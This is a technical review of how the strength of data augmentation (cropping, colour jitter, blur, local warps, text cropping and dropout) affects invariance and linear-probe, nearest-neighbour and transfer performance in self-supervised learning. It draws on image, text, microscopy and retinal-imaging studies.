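# How data augmentation strength shapes invariance and embedding quality in self-supervised learning

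## Self-supervised learning, augmentation strength and embedding quality

Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data, using a task that comes from the data itself. In one popular computer vision task, a program makes two copies of a photograph and randomly alters each one separately, by cropping it, shifting its colours and perhaps blurring it. A neural network then learns to give the two copies similar outputs. After training, the network turns any image into an embedding, a vector of typically 512 or 2,048 numbers, which simpler models can use to recognise species or find objects.

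Augmentation randomly alters training images, and choosing how severe the alterations should be involves an assumption about what matters in an image. A network that trains on copies of an image with different colours can lower its training loss by disregarding colour. That probably does little harm if the later task is telling dogs from lorries, but *Augmentation-aware Self-supervised Learning with Conditioned Projector* (2023) gives flower recognition, which depends on colour, as a case where such training can hurt.

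The overview *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) distinguishes reconstruction methods from joint-embedding methods. Reconstruction methods rebuild an input from a damaged version of it. Joint-embedding methods map two augmented copies of an input, called views, to nearby outputs. Augmentation strength matters most directly for joint-embedding methods, because their augmentations define which inputs should count as the same.

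### One training step

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced SimCLR, which many later experiments use as a starting point. Each training step takes a batch of N unlabelled images and applies two random augmentations, t and t′, to each image x, producing two views of it. If x shows a dog on a lawn, one view might be the dog's head, flipped and almost grey, and the other its back legs on over-bright grass. These two views form a positive pair, and views of other images in the batch serve as negative examples.

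Each view passes through two networks in turn. The encoder f, usually a standard image network such as ResNet-50, produces the embedding h = f(t(x)). A much smaller network, the projector g, maps the embedding to a further vector z = g(h), and the program computes the loss on z. An optimiser then nudges the weights of both networks in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next batch arrives. At the end of training, practitioners discard the projector and keep the encoder. (Vocabulary varies: some papers call h the "representation" and z the "embedding", so their results for "embeddings" describe the projector's output.)

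SimCLR's loss is a form of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, devised for predicting later parts of a signal, such as speech, from earlier ones. For a positive pair of views i and j it reads

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z_i and z_j are the projector's outputs for the two views. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The temperature τ is a small positive number, and lowering it magnifies differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over every other view in the batch, which includes the partner j and the 2(N − 1) views of other images. The fraction is therefore a probability, and the loss is that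 of a classifier identifying the true partner among these views. The program averages the loss over all the views in the batch.

For example, 256 images give 510 negatives. With τ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.02 if the partner has similarity 1 and every negative has similarity 0. If the partner's similarity falls to 0.5, the loss rises to about 1.5. If the network gives every image the same output, all similarities equal 1 and the loss is log 511, or about 6.2. This trivial solution, known as collapse, is therefore heavily penalized because of the negatives.

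Methods without negative examples need another guard against collapse. BYOL and SimSiam treat the two branches differently and pass gradients through only one of them, while Barlow Twins and VICReg use a loss that keeps each output dimension varied across the batch and uncorrelated with the others. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun wrote in *VICReg* (2021) that nobody clearly understood why the asymmetric designs work. *LeJEPA* (2025) replaced them with a regularising term in the loss, and its encoders did not collapse.

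### Why the loss rewards invariance, and where it stops

A network f is invariant to a transformation t if, for every input x,

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

It is equivariant to t if

$$f(t(x)) = \rho_t(f(x))$$

where ρ_t is an operation on the output that depends on the transformation and not on the input. Rotate a picture by 90 degrees and an invariant embedding stays where it was. An equivariant one moves in a predictable way, so the angle remains recoverable. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which ρ_t changes nothing. Trained networks satisfy either equation only approximately, which is why it makes sense to talk about more or less invariance.

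The pressure towards invariance is easiest to see in the limit of very many negatives. There, as Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved, the contrastive loss (after subtracting a constant that depends only on the number of negatives) splits into two terms:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\!\left[e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\right]\right]$$

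In their notation, f covers everything up to the point where the loss applies, x and y are a positive pair, and x⁻ is an unrelated input. The first term reaches its minimum exactly when both views of every pair get the same output. It penalises any difference between the two outputs, and two views of one image differ only in what the augmentation changed, such as colour or position. The second term is lowest when outputs spread evenly over the sphere, so the network still has to tell images apart. The easiest way to satisfy both terms is to encode what the two views share.

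None of this forces the encoder to become fully invariant. One reason is that the two terms can conflict: Wang and Isola note that with a finite dataset, no network can both match every pair perfectly and spread its outputs perfectly evenly. The more important reason is that the loss is computed on the projector's output, not directly on the embedding. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters with a linear projector W. If the embeddings of two views differ by a vector v, so that h₂ = h₁ + v, the projector outputs W^⊤h₁ and W^⊤h₁ + W^⊤v. When W^⊤v = 0, these outputs are identical and the first term is at its minimum, but the embeddings still differ by v. An encoder can therefore still encode colour as long as the projector removes it.

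In trained networks, the projector seems to remove much of the information about transformations that the embedding retains. When SimCLR's training included quarter-turn rotations, a classifier identified the rotation 67.6% of the time from the embedding but only 25.6% of the time from the projector's output, where guessing gives 25%. *Self-supervised learning of Split Invariant Equivariant representations* (2023) also reports a drop when predicting an object's rotation. R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, fell from 0.50 before the projector to 0.23 after it for SimCLR, and from 0.41 to 0.23 for VICReg. Some information remains after the projector, since in *Substance or Style* (2023) a classifier with a wide hidden layer recovered details of the transformation from SimCLR's projector output that a linear classifier had missed.

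This also explains why researchers train with a projector and then discard it. In *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, Chaudhry (2026) measured how widely a ResNet-18's outputs scatter across rotated copies of the same small CIFAR-10 photograph. The scatter was about 22 times smaller after the projector than before it. A linear classifier for the ten object classes scored 52.3% on the embeddings and 37.6% on the projector's output, so the projector had removed useful information along with information about rotation. Both accuracies are low and come from one short training run, but the explanation is now common. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) also gives over-specialisation for augmentation invariance as one reason to discard the projector.

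Cosentino and colleagues found that stronger augmentation pushed the projector towards invariance more than it did the encoder. They used a linear projector and one small-image dataset, so the same balance may not hold elsewhere. Still, their result suggests that a more demanding loss does not necessarily make the embedding more invariant to the same degree.

### What "stronger" means

Augmentation strength is how much augmentation can change an input. An experimenter can raise it by making each change larger, applying changes more often, or adding new kinds of change.

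Cropping can be a strong augmentation. A random resized crop cuts out a rectangle of random area and shape and stretches it to a fixed size. SimCLR draws the area from between 8% and 100% of the image, which is also the default range in PyTorch's *RandomResizedCrop*. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the smallest square crop is about 63 by 63 pixels, which the program enlarges about three and a half times in each direction. Most crops are much bigger, since areas drawn uniformly from that range average 54% of the image. But when both views are squares of the minimum size, placed at random, they share no pixels about 60% of the time. With a minimum area above 50%, any two crops must overlap.

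Cropping to the same percentage of an image's area is a stronger augmentation when the image is small. On CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixel images, an 8% crop is about 9 by 9 pixels. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) raised the minimum crop to 20%, about 14 by 14 pixels, because the images were small.

SimCLR controls the strength of colour distortion with a single setting, s. Contrast and saturation are multiplied by factors between 1 − 0.8s and 1 + 0.8s, and hue shifts by up to 0.2s of the colour wheel. The brightness setting is 0.8s, but implementations apply it differently, so two studies can report the same s without having applied quite the same augmentation. PyTorch's *ColorJitter* multiplies brightness by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 at s = 1/8 and between 0.2 and 1.8 at s = 1. A mid-grey pixel, 0.5 on a scale from black at 0 to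 white at 1, therefore ends up between 0.45 and 0.55 at the weak setting and between 0.1 and 0.9 at the strong one. TensorFlow's *tf.image.random_brightness*, the function in SimCLR's appendix, instead adds or subtracts a random amount, up to 0.1 at s = 1/8 and up to 0.8 at s = 1, enough to turn the same pixel completely black or white.

How often an augmentation is applied has a less straightforward effect than how large it is. SimCLR jitters the colours of a view with probability 0.8, turns it grey with probability 0.2 and blurs it with probability 0.5, choosing separately for each view. At a greyscale probability of 0.2, 32% of positive pairs combine one grey view with one colour view. This share rises to 50% at a probability of 0.5, but falls to zero at 1 because every view is grey. The encoder would then learn nothing about colour, but only because its training views contained none,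 and no pair would have trained it to match a grey dog with a brown dog.

Adding kinds of change means bringing in flips, rotations, blur or solarisation (which inverts the bright pixels). Experiments on strength often move several of these settings at once. Cosentino and colleagues compared three:

| Setting | Small | Moderate | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop area | 90–100% | 50–100% | 8–100% |
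| Colour setting s | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Horizontal flips | no | yes | yes |
| Probability of colour jitter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of greyscale | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Going from small to moderate widens the crop range, strengthens the colour changes and adds flips, so a difference between those two columns can't be attributed to any one of them. There is also no common scale for comparing a smaller crop with a larger s. The term "strong augmentation" means very little without the study's actual settings. For instance, the "large" column here has half the colour setting of SimCLR at s = 1.

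### What embedding quality measures

The usual test of embedding quality is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for a labelled dataset, train a linear classifier on them and report its accuracy on images it has not seen. Because the classifier is so simple, its accuracy depends mostly on the embeddings. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, Bardes and colleagues list accuracies of 69.3% for SimCLR and 73.2% for VICReg, compared with 76.5% for a network trained directly on the labels.

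A linear probe can only use information that a linear classifier can extract. When van den Oord and colleagues classified speech sounds from their model's output, a linear classifier reached 64.6% accuracy and a classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5%. A poor probe score may therefore mean that the information is missing, or that it is present but not linearly accessible.

A nearest-neighbour test gives each test image the most common label among the labelled images with the closest embeddings. It compares embeddings without training a classifier to reweight them. If a change of lighting moves an embedding a long way, its nearest neighbours may be images with the same lighting but a different subject. A linear probe could learn to give the lighting directions no weight. Remaining sensitivity to augmentation is therefore likely to reduce accuracy more in a nearest-neighbour test than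 in a linear probe.

Transfer tests evaluate an encoder on data or tasks it was not trained on. SimCLR's transfer tests used twelve image datasets, both with the encoder frozen and with fine-tuning, where training continues on the new labels. After fine-tuning, SimCLR beat a network pretrained with labels on five datasets, roughly tied on five and did worse on two, pets and flowers. Fine-tuning alters the encoder, so its results are weaker evidence about the original embeddings than those from a frozen encoder. Lee and colleagues test frozen encoders on a different task, object detection, which requires locating objects as well as naming them. An embedding that has become invariant to position could do worse on this task.

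Embedding quality always depends on the task. Van den Oord and colleagues observed that features good for transcribing speech may be less suited to identifying the speaker. Chaudhry gives the example of a classifier that sorts cat breeds by coat colour. Colour invariance would ruin this classifier, but might well help one that only has to tell cats from dogs. An ImageNet score measures how well embeddings separate ImageNet's categories, and an augmentation that raises it could lower the score on another task.

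Whether stronger augmentation helps therefore depends on whether it makes the encoder, and not just the projector, more invariant, and on whether that added invariance improves the embeddings for the intended task. Either condition may not hold.

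## Image experiments that vary augmentation strength

The most direct test of whether stronger augmentation helps is a sweep. An experimenter trains a new encoder from scratch at each of several values of one strength setting, with everything else fixed, and compares the encoders with a linear probe. Each value needs its own training run, so sweeps tend to use much shorter runs than those that produced a method's best published score.

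### SimCLR's colour sweep

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* reports the best-known sweep. It varies the colour augmentation strength s for ResNet-50 encoders trained with SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data). It compares these with ResNet-50s trained on the labels for 90 epochs with the same augmentations.

| Augmentation | SimCLR, linear probe | Trained on labels |
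|---|---|---|
| s = 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| s = 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| s = 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| s = 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| s = 1, plus blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| AutoAugment | 61.1% | 77.1% |

SimCLR's accuracy rose by 3.6 points as the colour distortion strength s increased from 1/8 to 1, and adding blur raised it by another 1.3. Supervised networks lost 1.3 points over the same range and slightly more with blur. AutoAugment, a set of augmentations chosen by automated search for supervised training, gave the supervised networks their best score but was worse for SimCLR than cropping with strong colour changes. Augmentations tuned for supervised learning can therefore be a poor choice for self-supervised learning.

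The sweep stops at s = 1, SimCLR's default. Successive doublings of s added 1.4, 1.6 and 0.6 points, so the curve was probably flattening, but these four values can't show whether s = 2 would have been better.

The supervised results also depend on training length. In a separate test in the SimCLR paper, adding colour distortion and blur to cropping lowered the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-50 from 76.5% to 75.3% after 90 epochs. After 500 epochs, the same addition raised it from 76.2% to 76.7%. A ResNet-50 with layers four times as wide gained a little even at 90 epochs, from 78.4% to 78.7%. With longer training or a bigger network, supervised learning may therefore tolerate strong augmentation better than the main table suggests.

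### Sweeps that go past the peak

In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested more extreme settings. For each value, they trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs with MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a large store of negative examples from earlier batches.

They varied the strength of colour augmentation from 0.125 to 2.5. Accuracy rose until about 1.0, the value SimCLR uses, and then fell. On SimCLR's scale, a strength of 2.5 lets hue shift by up to half the colour wheel in either direction, so a red flower can turn any colour.

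The cropping experiments varied the minimum crop area, where a smaller minimum means stronger augmentation. Accuracy peaked at a minimum of 20% of the image. With a nonlinear projector, it was more than one point lower at the common default of 8%. In this setup, SimCLR's colour default was therefore near the peak, but its crop default was too strong. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, raising the minimum from 8% to 20% also generally improved nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10.

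Both peaks were sharper with a nonlinear projector than with a linear one. This is a little surprising, since a flexible projector should absorb more of the invariance and so better protect the encoder from a poorly chosen augmentation setting. However, the comparison is confounded, at least in the crop sweep, because Tian and colleagues also used a higher temperature with the nonlinear projector (0.15 instead of 0.07).

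They found another peak by varying the distance between patches, without changing any pixels. From each high-resolution photograph they cut two patches of 64 by 64 pixels, with the second shifted across and down from the first by the same number of pixels. They trained a small network to match the patches, then tested it with linear probes on two other datasets, STL-10 and CIFAR-10. Among offsets from 64 to 384 pixels, 128 worked best on both. Even at 64 the patches only touch at a corner, so overlap can't explain the result. Nearby patches probably share too much incidental detail, such as texture and lighting, while distant ones may show unrelated things.

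Tian and colleagues explain these peaks by how much information the two views share, but one of their own experiments shows that accuracy also depends on which information is shared. They split each image into a blurred version and the fine detail that blurring removed, and used the two as a positive pair. The estimated shared information was highest at a blur width of 0.7 and fell with either more or less blurring. Accuracy kept rising up to a width of 1.0 before it fell, but it only fell as the width was reduced below 0.7.

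A recipe can still improve after one of its settings has peaked. When Tian and colleagues combined colour jitter, blur and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations from a fixed list, accuracy kept rising as they added more augmentation. They concluded that this combination had not yet reached its peak. It scored 63.6% after 100 epochs. Adding views made of shuffled image pieces raised accuracy to 65.9%, and switching to a nonlinear projector raised it to 67.3%. After 200 epochs the full recipe scored 70.1%, compared with 67.5% for MoCo v2, a closely related method with a milder recipe.

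SimCLR showed smaller gains of the same sort. Adding edge filtering, motion blur and two more colour operations to its default augmentations raised the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 points, from 69.3% to 70.0%. The two wider versions gained only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

Most later sweeps were run to test theories. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) varied crop and colour strength on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) varied augmentation settings on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their strength settings need converting before they can be compared with those in older papers. For example, the colour setting r in the first paper changes brightness, contrast and saturation by r and hue by 0.25r, so r = 1 corresponds to s = 1.25 in SimCLR.

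### Adding and removing kinds of change

Testing augmentations separately is difficult on ImageNet because the photographs come in different sizes and always need cropping and resizing. The SimCLR study therefore cropped each image once, used the unchanged crop as one view, and applied one or two further augmentations to it to make the other. Augmenting only one view lowers accuracy overall, but it makes it possible to compare augmentations.

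No single augmentation produced good embeddings, even though the network could identify the positive pairs almost perfectly. Combining two augmentations made the matching task harder and the embeddings much better. The best combination was random cropping and colour distortion.

The SimCLR paper suggests that this is because different crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Two crops of a red bus, for example, will both contain a lot of red. Plots of pixel intensities for several crops of two images showed that the colour distributions alone were enough to tell the images apart. A network that trains only on crops could therefore match crops of the same image by comparing colour histograms, without learning what the image shows, but colour distortion makes this shortcut unreliable.

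If this is right, the results of the colour sweep have two possible explanations. Stronger colour distortion may have made the embeddings less sensitive to colour, which would help because most ImageNet categories don't depend on it. Or it may have removed an easy solution and forced the network to learn shapes and parts, whether or not the embeddings lost their colour information. Both explanations predict the same rising curve, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

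Some evidence suggests that the encoder did not discard all colour information. In the SimCLR paper, a small classifier could use the embedding to tell colour images from greyscale ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 80% for guessing. This is an easy test, though, because an embedding could record that an image has colour without recording which colours.

The shortcut might also explain why two studies disagree about greyscale. Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, trained two early contrastive methods with different subsets of augmentations and tested them by nearest neighbour. Greyscale alone and flipping alone did about as well as no augmentation, and cropping gave most of the benefit. Kalibhat, Morningstar and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling the Effects of Data Augmentation and Format Transform in Self-Supervised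 Learning*, removed one augmentation at a time from a full set of six in SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo v2. Every removal lowered linear-probe accuracy. Removing cropping lowered it most, followed by removing greyscale.

Greyscale therefore seemed to help very little alone, but a lot when combined with other augmentations. A plausible explanation is that it mainly stops the network from matching crops by colour, so it has little effect when it is the only augmentation and there are no crops to match. This remains uncertain because the two studies used different methods and tests. Flipping also did little alone in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but removing it from SimCLR's default recipe lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 63.4%.

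Kalibhat and colleagues also tried adding a new family of augmentations to the full set. They converted one view of each image into its Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, altered some of the waves and converted the result back into a picture. Accuracies are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Method | Standard six augmentations | With Fourier augmentations |
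|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 69.2% (0.3) | 70.5% (0.1) |
| BYOL | 74.3% (0.5) | 74.7% (0.6) |
| MoCo v2 | 71.7% (0.7) | 73.0% (0.4) |
| SimSiam | 73.7% (0.2) | 74.3% (0.5) |

The gain for SimCLR is clear, but the gain for BYOL is smaller than the variation between runs. Kalibhat and colleagues interpret the results as support for diverse augmentation. They may be right, but adding a new kind of augmentation also increases the overall strength. They chose the strengths by eye so that the images changed visibly but their main content wasn't hidden, so the experiment doesn't show how much stronger the augmentations could have been.

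### Local distortions

*Random Field Augmentations for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Mansfield, Afkanpour and colleagues, 2023) provides a clearer case of a new augmentation that helps when mild and hurts when strong. An ordinary shift moves every pixel of an image by the same amount. This version varies the amount from place to place, which warps the image like unevenly stretched rubber. It draws the shifts from a Gaussian random field, a random pattern in which nearby points have similar values.

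Two parameters control the strength. The scale α limits the size of the shifts, and the exponent γ controls how smoothly they vary, with lower values giving a rougher warp. For each image, the program draws both at random from a chosen range. Mansfield and colleagues added local shifts to SimCLR's usual augmentations, trained on ImageNet, and ran linear probes on ImageNet and iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of plant and animal species.

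| Local shift | Range of γ | Range of α | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.56% | 38.73% |
| Smooth, small | 7–10 | 0–1/3 | 72.23% | 42.31% |
| Smooth, large | 7–10 | 0–1 | 69.17% | 41.80% |
| Rough, small | 3–7 | 0–1/3 | 69.81% | 40.46% |
| Rough, large | 3–7 | 0–1 | 65.95% | 39.64% |

On ImageNet, only the mildest of the nine augmentation settings beat the baseline, by 1.7 points, and the strongest fell 4.6 points below it. On iNaturalist, all nine beat the baseline, so the same encoder could be worse than the baseline on one dataset and better on the other. The mildest setting was the best of the nine on both datasets.

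How often the program applied the distortion also mattered. With the mild setting, ImageNet accuracy was 72.07% when each view had a 40% chance of distortion, 71.40% at 60% and 72.23% at 80%. The dip at 60% suggests that differences of about half a point could be noise, although Mansfield and colleagues describe the results as a rise to a maximum at 80%. The drop to 69.29% when every view was distorted is less likely to be noise. It possibly happened because the encoder never trained on an unwarped image, whereas the probe's test images were presumably unwarped.

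Among other local changes, stretching and shearing helped on ImageNet, while rotation and colour changes slightly lowered accuracy. Mansfield and colleagues also combined pairs of spatial distortions, reducing each one so that the total stayed within the same bounds. They report that this generally helped on ImageNet, but only one of the six pairs, scaling with shearing, beat both of its components. It reached 72.35%, barely above the 72.23% from local shifts alone.

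### Crop software, training length and newer networks

The same crop setting can produce different distributions of crop sizes in different software. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) found that PyTorch's standard function draws the crop's area uniformly from the allowed range, while TensorFlow's draws its height uniformly. Area grows with the square of height, so TensorFlow produces more small crops. With a minimum area of 8%, and ignoring crops that don't fit the image, about 23% of TensorFlow's crops cover less than a fifth of the image, compared with 13% of PyTorch's.

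The SimCLR paper describes its crop areas as uniform, but its results came from TensorFlow, so its crops were probably smaller than that implies. Tian and colleagues used PyTorch's crop function, so an 8% minimum area was a weaker augmentation in their sweep than in SimCLR.

Chou then measured how much this matters by training 522 small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, on ImageNet's labels. With a minimum crop size of 5% and 30 epochs of training, accuracy was 65.55% with TensorFlow's crop and 67.35% with PyTorch's. After 300 epochs the two were nearly equal, at 79.75% and 79.73%.

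Training length also moved the peak. These are the accuracies for PyTorch's crop, averaged over three networks at each setting:

| Epochs | Minimum crop 2.5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67.08% | 68.26% | 69.26% | 69.67% |
| 90 | 76.81% | 77.21% | 77.35% | 77.16% |
| 150 | 78.58% | 78.75% | 78.51% | 78.43% |
| 300 | 79.80% | 79.62% | 79.13% | 78.86% |

The weakest augmentation was best in the shortest run, and the strongest was best in the longest. The differences in the middle rows are small, but the reversal between 30 and 300 epochs is much larger than the variation between runs. Chou saw the same shift with a second optimiser. He suggests that strong augmentation delays memorisation of the training images. A short run ends before memorisation starts anyway, so the extra difficulty only slows learning.

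Augmentation strength depended on the size of the smallest crops, not the average crop size. Two ways of drawing crops gave similar results when their smallest 5% were about the same size. Drawing more crops from near the lower limit, without lowering the limit itself, did not improve accuracy. Reporting only the range of crop areas may therefore leave out the part of the distribution that matters most.

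These networks trained on labels, so the results may not carry over to self-supervised learning. A contrastive network has no labels to memorise, and augmentation defines its task as well as varying its data. There is weak evidence that stronger augmentation slows contrastive training too. *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) timed a ResNet-18 training to 67.5% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Training took 7.05 hours with colour jitter and blur at half their default strength, 7.20 hours at the default, and 7.35 hours at 1.5 times the default. The gap between the weakest and strongest settings is only about twice its standard error, and the test measured speed, not final accuracy.

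There is less evidence from large, current networks. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tested a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet-22k, a much bigger dataset than the usual 1,000-category ImageNet. Removing the random colour changes, which were applied independently to each view, greatly reduced accuracy in classifying images and in labelling individual pixels. By contrast, removing any one of three other parts of the method changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Colour augmentation still matters at this scale, but removing it entirely doesn't show which strength is best.

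If contrastive training behaves like Chou's networks trained on labels, the best augmentation strength for a long run is higher than a short sweep suggests. Tian and colleagues found that a minimum crop area of 20% worked best in 100-epoch runs, while SimCLR's best published results came from 1,000 epochs. A minimum of 8% could be too strong for 100 epochs but about right for 1,000. Only a sweep at the full training length would settle this.

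## Strength experiments on text, scientific images and reconstruction models

In most sweeps on photographs, accuracy rises with augmentation strength and, if the sweep goes far enough, falls again. There are fewer experiments on other data and other training tasks, and many compare only two or three settings. They can show whether stronger augmentation helped, but rarely the strength at which it stopped helping.

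### Text: crops and dropout

A photograph stays recognisable when its colours change, but deleting one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Two common ways of making positive pairs from text avoid editing individual words. Cropping takes two passages from the same document. Dropout randomly sets a share of the network's internal values to zero, so processing the same sentence twice produces two slightly different embeddings. *SimCSE* (2021), which introduced dropout pairs, calls dropout a minimal form of augmentation. Cropping is much stronger because the two passages can have no words in common.

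González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025), in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, compared the two under the same training setup. They fine-tuned MPNet, a language model with 110 million parameters, on 24,347 abstracts of machine learning papers, using a contrastive loss. For cropping, each positive pair was two passages of two consecutive sentences from one abstract, which could overlap but not coincide. For dropout, it was one such passage processed twice. They then tested the embeddings on 19 tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings. Scores are percentages, and higher is better:

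| Type of task | Before fine-tuning | Dropout | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Reranking search results | 41.8 | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Retrieval | 11.8 | 24.2 | 31.8 |
| Sentence similarity | 52.0 | 65.9 | 73.4 |
| Classification | 61.6 | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| Average of the five | 38.9 | 46.9 | 51.8 |

Cropping beat dropout on 16 of the 19 tasks. Dropout led by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the other three, which all involved classifying sentiment, in product reviews, film reviews and tweets. Two passages from one document usually share a topic but can differ in tone, so training on crops might weaken information about tone. The differences are small, though, and scientific abstracts contain little sentiment to learn from.

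Cropping also did better with two other language models, by 5.0 points for BERT and 1.1 for RoBERTa. When MPNet was fine-tuned separately on each of six text collections, cropping averaged 55.8% in a nearest-neighbour test and dropout averaged 49.1%. On Reddit posts, dropout lowered the original model's score from 62.6% to 57.8%, while cropping raised it to 72.0%.

These models had no projector, so the loss acted directly on the embeddings. In image models, this would probably have removed useful information from them. After training with crops, the last layer still gave the best embeddings on average, although the layer before it was better for classification and sentence similarity.

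The result contradicts *SimCSE*, which favoured dropout over cropping. *SimCSE*'s crops removed 10%, 20% or 30% of a single sentence, which can change its meaning, and the comparison used only one sentence-similarity benchmark. The benchmark can't fully explain the disagreement, because González-Márquez and colleagues found cropping ahead on it too, by 71.7% to 67.9%. The kind of crop seems a more likely reason, but the training texts also differed.

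There is less evidence on how strong the cropping should be. González-Márquez and colleagues varied the number of sentences in each passage and found that two worked best, with accuracy generally falling as passages got longer. Longer passages from the same abstract overlap more, so this result suggests that stronger augmentation helped. However, longer passages needed more memory, so they had to use smaller batches with fewer negatives. Accuracy fell when they strengthened the augmentation differently, by hiding random words in the cropped passages.

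The most direct measure of dropout's strength is the share of values it sets to zero. *SIFTER* (2023), a variation on SimCSE, tested rates of 10%, 15% and 20% and performed best at 15%. But in *Deep Augmentation* (2023), 50% dropout at one chosen layer beat SimCSE, which had already tuned its rate between 0% and 20%. The best rate therefore depends on where the dropout is applied. The same layer-specific dropout lowered performance in supervised training, much as strong colour changes did for SimCLR's supervised networks.

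### Scientific images

Images in biology and medicine often look alike, and the important differences can be small. In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on 135,484 microscope images of zebrafish embryos. They used SwAV, which trains a network to assign both views of an image to the same cluster. The downstream task was to sort embryos into ten classes, including normal, dead and seven kinds of developmental defect.

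The experiments started with cropping alone and added 15 more augmentations one at a time, with a new encoder trained at each step. The cropping was mild, trimming at most a tenth of the image at the borders. The table gives the results after each group of related augmentations was added. The nearest-neighbour test used 20 neighbours, and the non-linear probe was a small neural network trained on the frozen embeddings.

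| Augmentations so far | Nearest neighbour | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping only | 53.1% | 72.1% | 73.0% |
| + flips and rotation | 63.3% | 76.6% | 77.0% |
| + three brightness and contrast changes | 71.4% | 79.4% | 79.1% |
| + sharpening and two kinds of blur | 72.7% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| + three kinds of distortion | 74.8% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| + three kinds of noise | 74.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
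| + solarisation | 71.3% | 82.7% | 85.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the first three groups. Nearest-neighbour accuracy gained the most, which fits the idea that leftover sensitivity to augmentation hurts this test more than a linear probe. The best set of augmentations depended on the test. Linear-probe accuracy peaked at 85.7% after the eighth augmentation (motion blur), non-linear accuracy at 85.8% after the eleventh (optical distortion), and nearest-neighbour accuracy at 76.1% after the fourteenth (Gaussian noise).

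The steps did not increase strength equally. For each view, the program had a 50% chance of applying a single augmentation from the brightness group, and the same chance for each of the blur, distortion and noise groups. Adding a second kind of blur therefore made the blurring more varied but no more frequent, while starting a new group added another possible change to each view. The first brightness change raised linear-probe accuracy by 2.9 points and sharpening raised it by 4.7, but the first distortion lowered it by 0.6 and the first kind of noise by 1.3.

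The late changes are hard to interpret because each result comes from a single training run and 781 test images, so one percentage point is about eight embryos. Solarisation, for example, lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy by 3.1 points and raised non-linear accuracy by 1.6. Lautenschlager and colleagues concluded that the number of augmentations mattered more than which ones they used. Their experiment can't really separate the two because they added the augmentations in only one order, and rotation might have helped just as much if it had come last.

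Even with the full set of augmentations, the encoder remained sensitive to how the images were taken. In a two-dimensional plot after a longer run of 800 epochs, the embeddings were grouped mainly by which of two microscopes had produced the image, and the defects were visible only as smaller differences within each group. Random changes in brightness, blur and noise apparently did not cover the real difference between the microscopes.

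*Enhancing Contrastive Learning for Retinal Imaging via Adjusted Augmentation Scales* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a larger medical study, found that weaker augmentation was better. The study used 1.4 million retinal photographs and DINO, which trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself, using both large and small crops. The strong setting drew small crops from 5–40% of the image and large ones from 40–100%, and changed brightness and contrast by up to 40%. The weak setting drew small crops from 20–50% and large ones from 50–100%, with changes of up to 20%.

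They fine-tuned both models on six diagnosis datasets and measured AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the classes. The weak setting scored 0.010 to 0.043 higher on five datasets and tied on the sixth. Adding blur, noise and uneven lighting to the weak setting lowered the score on five of the six. When they tested models on images from a different dataset of the same disease, the weak setting scored higher in only four of six comparisons, and by small margins.

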